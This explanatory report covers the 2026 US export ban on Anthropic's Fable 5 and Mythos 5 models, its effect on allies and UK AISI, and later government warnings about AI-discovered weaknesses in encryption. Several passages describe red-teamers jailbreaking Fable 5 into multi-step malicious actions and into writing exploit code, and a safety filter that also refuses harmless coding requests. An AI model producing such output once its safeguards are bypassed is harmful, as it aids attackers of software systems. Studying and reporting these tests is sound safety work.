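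Critics drew different lessons from Britain's loss of access to Mythos 5.1. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. A British law could keep an untested model off the British market, but it would have little effect on a model that Anthropic offered only to Americans, and it could not override an American export ban. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought it unserious to base a national AI strategy on UK AISI for more than another two years, because the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset.

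McBride may underestimate what the United States gets in return. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, American officials who exclude UK AISI also lose a second opinion on models their own agencies will use. That gives Britain some bargaining power, which most other allies lack.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute put more effort into work that needs no privileged access, such as its testing software and research on verifying what AI systems do. For national cyber agencies, the equivalent is to use a model to find and fix flaws in their most important systems as soon as they get it. Those repairs will last even if Washington later withdraws the model, whereas evaluating its successor will require permission again.

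## The June 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models

The US government had already cut allies off from American models once before the September request about UK AISI. In June 2026, it used export law to ban foreign access to Anthropic's models, and the ban applied equally to allied governments and rivals.

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic described the Mythos 5 release as "in collaboration with the US government" in a launch announcement quoted in NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026). On Friday afternoon the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. That night Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including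 Americans.

News reports give different lengths for the shutdown because they count to different end dates. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, which is the count in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). De Mooy calls it a 19-day shutdown, which is also correct because Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Some American organisations waited only two weeks for Mythos 5, which the government cleared for them on 26 June.

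### What officials knew when they acted

The US government had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that government testers, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

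On launch day Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, wrote that he and a colleague had got malicious answers to single questions from the model within hours of getting access. After two more days they could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious actions in a row. The Stack quotes him describing "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak".

The order seems to have followed a different finding, by researchers at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised it with senior officials (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

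A US official explained the ban in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Another company's claim of a jailbreak had alarmed the administration, which tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

Punto Informatico's *Leader politici vogliono usare i modelli di Anthropic* reports that Wired's sources instead attributed the order to Anthropic giving Mythos 5 to SK Telecom, a South Korean operator that US officials believed had links to China. A spokesperson called this false. The SK Telecom explanation would explain why the order singled out foreigners. The jailbreak does not explain that, since an American could have used the same technique. But the official's account has more support, because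 Anthropic also traces the order to Amazon's report.

### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The government can send one without first writing a rule for the whole industry. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers:

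- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by News Times.

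Mayer Brown, a law firm, doubts that either power extends to the ban. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text to a data centre and gets text back, but the model stays in the data centre. Commerce's export bureau, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control so long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let the bureau control remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it couldn't already. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, and Commerce had never before used it to require licences for the whole world. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

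### Deemed exports and an online service

US export rules can apply to a conversation between two people in the same office. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on its staff, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". The rules ordinarily exempt US permanent residents, so the company needs to know the engineer's immigration status as well as her nationality.

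Lutnick's letter expressly covered deemed exports and applied "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including inside the United States. A chip company can comply with such a rule because it can check its engineers' papers. An online service usually has only a user's email address, payment card and rough location, none of which establishes nationality, so it can't distinguish a French nurse in Ohio from her American colleague.

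Many requests to a model also come from other software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that the order could cover foreign employees who reached the models indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent. If a hospital's 400 staff shared a scheduling tool that called Fable 5 through one account, and five of them were foreign nationals, Anthropic would see a single American customer. Only the hospital could identify the five, and it would have to block them from the tool or switch the tool to another model.

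The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". With months to prepare, it could have asked business customers to certify their users' nationalities, though false declarations would have been hard to catch.

### Who was exempt

The order of 12 June had no exemption for allies. It covered their nationals and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Lutnick's second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, all of them American, and for their foreign employees and Anthropic's.

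| Group | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved US organisations | No access, because Anthropic had suspended both models | Mythos 5, including for foreign employees | Mythos 5; Fable 5 from 1 July |
| Other American users | No access, for the same reason | No access | Fable 5 from 1 July |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Barred | Exempt for Mythos 5 only | No licence needed |
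| Allied governments and foreign Glasswing partners | Barred | Barred | Fable 5 from 1 July; still waiting for Mythos 5 |
| UK AISI | Barred by the order's wording; no known exemption | No known exemption | No licence needed |

Neither government is known to have announced whether UK AISI received a licence. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumed that it had not, and pointed out on 15 June that while the ban lasted, UK AISI could not help Anthropic fix the weaknesses that worried Washington. Its help would have been valuable, because it had just shown that it could find such weaknesses quickly.

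Anthropic said the ban did not affect its other models, so Canada and New Zealand should have been able to keep using the older Mythos Preview, which they had recently received. Neither country confirmed this. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the ban ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

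### How allies reacted

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for a British exemption, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that administration officials had indicated they were more likely to relax the ban for everyone than for Britain alone. The administration eventually relaxed it for everyone.

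The ban then became a main subject of the G7 summit in Évian, France. Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reported that the EU saw it as proof that Europe needed "technological sovereignty". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on a single provider. President Macron objected that the United States could turn off AI models overnight and damage European businesses. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted democracies to have unrestricted access to the best models to protect their infrastructure.

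The ban probably did less immediate damage to most users than these speeches imply, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. The leaders had better reason to worry about another ban, because some customers' software switches automatically to the newest model. Banning that model could disable a service whose managers never chose to use it.

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who attended the summit, said all G7 countries should have access to cyber defence tools. The participants discussed a list of "trusted partners" that would keep access during future restrictions. Chatham House warned that such a list would deepen fears of a security gap between the countries on it and the rest. The administration was still refusing G7 allies the models on 16 June, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access*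 (2026). During the ban, the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued their joint call to action on frontier AI, although four of the five countries had no assured access to Anthropic's newest model.

### The terms of the models' return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined the talks. Capacity, citing Wired, reported that the government wanted every jailbreak blocked before it would let Fable 5 return. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently achieve that.

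The government settled for less than it had wanted. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and CAISI was by then reportedly under orders not to publish its own.

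Lutnick's letter of 26 June recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. According to DW, his letter of 30 June dropped the licence requirement altogether after the company agreed, among other conditions, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

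In its own list of commitments, Anthropic said it would give government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It also promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks and reserve computing power for government research. After the dispute, officials had thus been promised better information about future models than they had before Fable 5's launch.

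SC Media UK reported that Fable 5 returned after Anthropic introduced a system for verifying nationality. Anthropic does not mention such a system in its own account, and it had no obvious need for one once the licence requirement ended.

### Security, proportionality and notice

The government had a serious security argument. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, only safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking ability. A foreign intelligence service that learned to bypass them could start using that ability the same day. Officials who waited for complete proof might act too late. UK AISI's results support this concern more than Amazon's do, since they suggest a skilled team could make Fable 5 take several harmful steps after a few days' work.

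Anthropic called the response disproportionate. It found that several weaker models could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Fable 5's filters also block harmless requests, so a user who gets past them may get help only with routine work. Anthropic says this was the case with Amazon's technique. The comparison with other models shows that Amazon's results gave an attacker little new, but it does not show what the same technique would have produced against a harder target.

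More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the ban. They argued that the ban slowed the search for software flaws, and that Anthropic's models were only modestly better than rivals such as China's Kimi 2.7, which anyone could still use.

The ban also served its stated purpose poorly. It did not bar American criminals from using the jailbreak, and only Anthropic's decision to shut down completely prevented that. If the aim was to give American agencies time to strengthen their defenses, the shutdown worked against it by taking Mythos 5 away from the American companies and agencies that could have used it to find flaws in their own systems. They did not start to regain access for two weeks. A request to suspend Fable 5 but leave Mythos 5 with vetted defenders would have addressed the reported jailbreak with much less disruption,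 although the government says Anthropic had already refused a request to pause.

Anthropic and the administration dispute how much warning the company received. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, while the administration says the company did not take the concern seriously. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask when officials had first raised the matter and whether Anthropic had been able to see the evidence and fix the problem. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested rival models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

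Anthropic's customers had no warning. Legion, a legal technology company whose developers in Canada lost access, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. The legal doubts could therefore remain if Commerce sends another such letter. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control with technical thresholds.

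Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures. Such a law would protect American developers better than it would protect allies, who would have no part in the decision. On 30 June, when the licence requirement was no longer in force, Anthropic had still not restored its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5 and was "coordinating" with the US government over when to do so.

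## When private findings become public warnings

Most organisations that have to repair their systems never receive a confidential briefing or access to a restricted model. They depend on public warnings, which attackers can read too. A hospital's managers may want proof of the danger before they pay for repairs, but the same proof could help an attacker find the weakness.

Officials dealt with this differently in three warnings they issued in 2026.

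| | Five Eyes statement, 22 June | NCSC advice, December | US encryption warnings, 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials disclosed | A forecast that AI would transform hacking within months | A test, its results and its limits | AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use |
| What they left out | The evidence for the forecast | Nothing the advice is known to depend on | Which encryption, how weak it is and who found out |
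| What they asked for | Standard precautions, and the use of AI in defence | Standard precautions, carried out faster | A faster move to newer encryption |
| What outsiders could check | Whether the forecast came true, and only roughly | The test's method and results | Almost nothing |

### The Five Eyes statement

In June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) described their three-page statement as light on details. The statement mostly restated core advice, such as patching quickly and keeping systems offline unless they need to be online. The agencies also urged defenders to use AI to find weaknesses sooner, while the American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models was in force.

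The agencies expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, but they gave no measure for checking later whether they were right. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that they also warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years". This warning is easier to support because, for example, UK AISI had already seen Mythos Preview fail on the Cooling Tower range in April and a newer version complete it in May.

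Later events partly support the forecast as well. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but two did. This is evidence that the models' skill grew faster than experts expected, but it isn't evidence that attacks on real organisations changed as much.

There is no public evidence that the statement drew on developers' confidential briefings. The agencies may have known more than they published, or they may have relied on the same tests as everyone else. The difference matters little to a company deciding whether to patch faster, because faster patching is worthwhile even if the forecast is wrong. But company directors need better evidence to decide whether to replace expensive equipment, and the statement gave them little.

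### The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy

The NCSC repeated its advice in December, just after UK AISI publicly reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated network without human help. In a response published by Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the NCSC advised organisations to remove internet access from systems that do not need it, know who owns each connected system, deal with vulnerabilities within hours, and take old systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them. He also recommended continuous monitoring, tested backups and the ability to isolate a compromised system while keeping critical services running.

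Haigh acknowledged that this advice was not new but said the urgency was, and readers could judge that for themselves from UK AISI's results.

They could also see which precautions the test supported. The models got through Zero Energy's technical protections, but no security team was watching, so the test could not measure how well monitoring would have worked. A company choosing between another barrier and a team to look for intruders has some reason to consider the team first. Organisations also cannot meet Haigh's target of hours if no patch exists yet, a limit the test did not explore. Exploits often arrive before patches do, and until a patch is ready, isolating the system may be the only option.

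### Post-quantum cryptography

The encryption warnings concerned a different kind of weakness, in the mathematics that software uses to keep information secret. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers someone has multiplied together. An ordinary computer would take far too long to do this for numbers as large as those RSA uses, but a large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could do it quickly.

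Post-quantum cryptography replaces such methods with ones based on problems that researchers believe are hard for both kinds of computer. In 2024 NIST published two such standards based on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which prove that a message or a piece of software is genuine.

Governments want organisations to switch to quantum-resistant encryption before quantum computers arrive, because adversaries can copy encrypted data now and keep it until they can read it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls this strategy "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose a foreign intelligence service records a diplomatic message in 2026 that must stay secret until 2050. If the service can first break the encryption in 2045, it reads the message five years too early. A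 mathematical discovery that brought that date forward to 2036 would let it read the message 14 years too early. Security measures the diplomats install after 2026 cannot protect the copy the service already has.

### Anthropic's published result

On 30 November, two days before the government's warnings, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Before publishing them, Anthropic shared the results with the US government and, on 16 November, with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent researchers.

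CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that, at the key sizes people use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), citing CyberScoop, reports that the attack would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. The result matters more in the long run, because if engineers made the standards' keys much larger, security against quantum computers would grow more slowly than researchers had believed. CIRG expects others to improve the attack, and Anthropic said it is now less confident in the long-term security of the "structured" lattices on which both standards rely. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices,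 which are slower to use.

Anyone with the mathematical training can check this work on paper. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for many websites, published its own analysis a day later, and that the NCSC also found no practical threat. In Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, pointed out that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist. Researchers therefore cannot run the attack to test the estimate of how much computation it needs.

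Even this fairly orderly disclosure caused alarm. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough" in codebreaking theory was coming, though it would not endanger systems in use. Two days later an Anthropic engineer posted a link to CIRG's website, and people began to speculate that AI had broken encryption. The Tech Portal reported that some experts had told CNN the lack of information caused undue panic online and in boardrooms. The speculation also seems to have reached Congress. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reported that, hours before the papers appeared, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked for a classified briefing from Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies on whether advanced models could break encryption.

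### The two American statements of 2 December

On 2 December the NSA addressed the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which hold classified information or support military and intelligence missions. It said AI companies had recently told it of findings that weaken "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It said these findings, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The NSA told operators to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

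The same day, the NSA, CISA and ONCD issued a joint statement for a much wider audience, including banks, hospitals and energy companies. They confirmed the disclosures but concluded, after consulting the technology companies, that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They also urged government and industry to upgrade faster. According to The Paypers, the statement contained no timetable, no technical requirements and no details of the affected encryption.

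The NSA signed both texts, and they are logically compatible, although they can seem to disagree. The joint statement rules out a threat that is both immediate and widespread, but an attack could still work on a few systems now or threaten many later. The word "significant" does not specify when the harm would occur or how widely. The NSA also applied it to the discoveries and quantum computing together, so it did not claim that the discoveries alone were significant.

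Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, went slightly further on 3 December when he told journalists that "there is no immediate threat" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The table compares the three descriptions with four possible situations.

| Possible situation | NSA: "significant" | Joint statement: not "immediate and widespread" | Whitehouse: not "immediate" |
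|---|---|---|---|
| An attack works today on encryption that most websites use | Fits | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| An attack works today on an old method that few systems use | Fits if those systems matter | Fits | Ruled out |
| An attack will work in some years on common encryption | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| An attack will work in some years on a rare method | Fits if those systems matter | Fits | Fits |

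If Whitehouse chose his words precisely, only the last two situations are possible. The prime minister's spokeswoman used the full American phrase the same day, so he may not have. The third situation would explain the difference in tone, because an intelligence agency whose messages must stay secret for decades has to worry now about an attack that becomes practical in ten years, while a shop taking card payments mostly does not.

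The two statements therefore differ mainly in audience and emphasis. But someone who saw only a headline about one of them could easily have been left too frightened or too relaxed.

### What the NSA asked operators to do

The NSA wanted operators to list every place where their systems use cryptography and to require approved post-quantum methods in anything new they buy. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency particularly emphasized the signatures devices use to check their built-in software, because operators may be unable to change these after purchase. A radio bought in 2027 and used for 15 years would depend on the same signature check until 2042. The NSA advised operators to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately.

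Little of this was new. In August 2023 the NSA, CISA and NIST had warned in the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* that adversaries could target sensitive information to decrypt later. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. Under the government's timetable, agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, and the rest by 2035. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the December warning came a month before an existing 1 January deadline for national security systems. The NSA might have issued a reminder about that deadline anyway, but it would not have needed to mention secret discoveries by AI companies.

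The NSA's technical guidance prompted outsiders to look for clues. It told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods, some of which are widely used to secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance does not describe these methods as broken, and that none had been approved for national security systems. The guidance also permits RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. The NSA would be unlikely to allow this if it knew of a practical attack on such keys, so the stopgap is modest evidence that they are not in immediate danger.

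### Who had advance notice

At first it was unclear whether the NSA was referring to Anthropic's papers. Matishak and Martin noted two signs that it was not: the NSA mentioned more than one company, and its guidance still recommended the lattice-based standards. A US official then told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, but would not name the companies that had disclosed it (Hindustan Times ran the story as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). Whitehouse confirmed the next day that the discovery was separate, "new" and "valid". He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

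Within hours, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle said in a joint statement that they "strongly support" the government's guidance and were helping organisations to adopt it. A company could sign without having made the discovery or knowing what it was. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, did say that his company had been told something. "Yes, we were briefed on something," he wrote, according to Arab News, adding that it was "a big deal" and that he could not give all the details yet. He did not say who had briefed the company. Briefing Cloudflare made sense because it can upgrade the encryption on many websites without waiting for each owner to act.

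Whitehouse said that Britain's NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that questions about who had made it were "for NSA". This is the clearest public confirmation that an American agency passed an ally classified information originating with AI developers, though the information concerned a mathematical discovery, not a test of a particular model. The published accounts do not date the exchange, so the NCSC may have had weeks to prepare or may have heard shortly before journalists did.

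No public evidence shows whether Canada, Australia or New Zealand heard in advance. A European Commission spokesman said the EU shared the NSA's concerns, but he may have learned of them from the public statement.

British officials do not seem to have considered the discovery an emergency. The NCSC kept its timetable, which calls for organisations to move their highest-priority systems by about the end of 2030 and finish by 2035. Whitehouse thought this was enough to manage the risk, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, though he wanted organisations that could move sooner to do so. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He also said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection and most people only needed to keep their devices up to date. The British advice was more useful to the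 public than either American statement because it gave ordinary users, large organisations and operators of critical systems different things to do.

### Comparison with coordinated vulnerability disclosure

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software maker privately, and the two publish it once users can install a fix. Researchers often set a deadline of 45 or 90 days so that the maker cannot delay indefinitely. OpenAI followed this custom when it reported the V8 flaws to Google.

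Anthropic followed this custom fairly closely with its lattice papers, privately notifying experts and the government and then publishing in full two weeks later. Publication was relatively safe because the attack was impractical. The discovery behind the NSA's warning resembles the early stage of this process, when people who can help learn the details and everyone else waits. But it differs in several ways.

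No single company can fix an encryption method. Google could repair V8 and send the update to Chrome users, but thousands of companies build RSA and similar methods into their products. NIST can withdraw a standard, but it cannot update a bank's card readers. Two computers also can't use a new method together until both support it, so replacement takes years and a 90-day deadline would achieve little.

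Even completely replacing an encryption method would not protect messages an adversary has already recorded, whereas a Chrome update closes a flaw for everyone who installs it.

A warning about an encryption method also reveals more than a software warning does. A browser maker can tell people to install the latest version without explaining the flaw, although attackers can sometimes work it out by comparing the old and new code. Officials who name a weak encryption method tell every codebreaking agency which mathematics to study, and those agencies may have their own AI models to help. The NSA has already told them that there is a weakness to find, but because it hasn't named the method, they must search much more widely.

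Secrecy also becomes less useful with time. If one AI company's model can make a discovery, a rival's may make the same one a few months later, while organisations need years to replace their encryption. The NSA referred to discoveries by "companies", in the plural, and if two of them found the same weakness independently, others could too. Withholding the details may protect the most important systems for the first few months, but it is unlikely to protect everyone until 2035.

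When a software maker is the first to hear of a weakness, it wants its product fixed, but the NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it might benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about. The NSA's public advice works against that interest, because foreign governments can follow the advice too. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the NSA has withheld only what would help attackers.

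### Alarm without evidence

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption, but still thought businesses should adopt the new methods quickly. Others tried to guess what the NSA knew. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter thought that a laboratory might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack the mathematics behind RSA and similar methods, or that the NSA was worried about Anthropic's lattice result. The second guess does not fit what the US official and Whitehouse said. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reported that Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks suspected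 that a rumour about AI cracking 2,048-bit RSA had prompted the warning. Whitehouse's confirmation is good evidence that a real discovery was behind the warning, but it is not fully independent, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from the Americans and it is not publicly known whether British mathematicians checked it.

Officials had sound reasons to keep the details secret. If 70% of British traffic has post-quantum protection, 30% lacks it, and states are the attackers most likely to exploit a difficult mathematical weakness. Organisations can also do most of the work the NSA requested without knowing which older method is weak. They have to list their encryption, buy better equipment and isolate what they cannot fix. Philip Reiner, who heads the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that the laboratories had disclosed responsibly and the government had moved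 fast.

However, secrecy makes it harder to decide what to fix first. Suppose a hospital can afford to upgrade either the encryption on records it sends elsewhere or the signature check on its infusion pumps. The records would be more urgent if the weakness were in key exchange, because someone may already be intercepting and storing them. If it were in signatures, the hospital would need to fix the pumps first, because an attacker could install forged software that changes a dose. The NSA's public warning does not help the hospital choose, though a flaw in the mathematics behind RSA would affect both.

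A reader who thought the NSA was warning about Anthropic's papers might conclude that the lattice-based replacements were weak and put off adopting them, the opposite of what the agency wanted. The NSA could have prevented this with one sentence explaining that the discoveries were separate. Officials told journalists as much within about a day, so they evidently did not consider the information too dangerous to publish.

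The discoverers could also have let outsiders check the claim without publishing the method. CIRG's members had reviewed Anthropic's papers in confidence for two weeks, and a similar panel could examine the secret discovery and report only whether the warning was proportionate. No public account mentions such a review. The discoverers could also publish a hash of their findings, a short code computed from a document, which changes if anyone alters the document. Once they released the findings, readers could confirm that the document had existed in December and that nobody had since made the findings look stronger. Until then, the hash would not prove that the discovery was correct, so a panel would do more to answer the present charge of alarmism.

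Organisations that can replace an encryption method quickly need the missing details less. The NSA, the NCSC and CIRG all recommend this ability, known as cryptographic agility, and the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) explains that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. A bank that can change methods across its systems in a month can wait for officials to name the weak one, but a bank that needs five years has to start now without knowing which it is. Agility would also make disclosure safer, because officials could name a broken method once most users could drop it.
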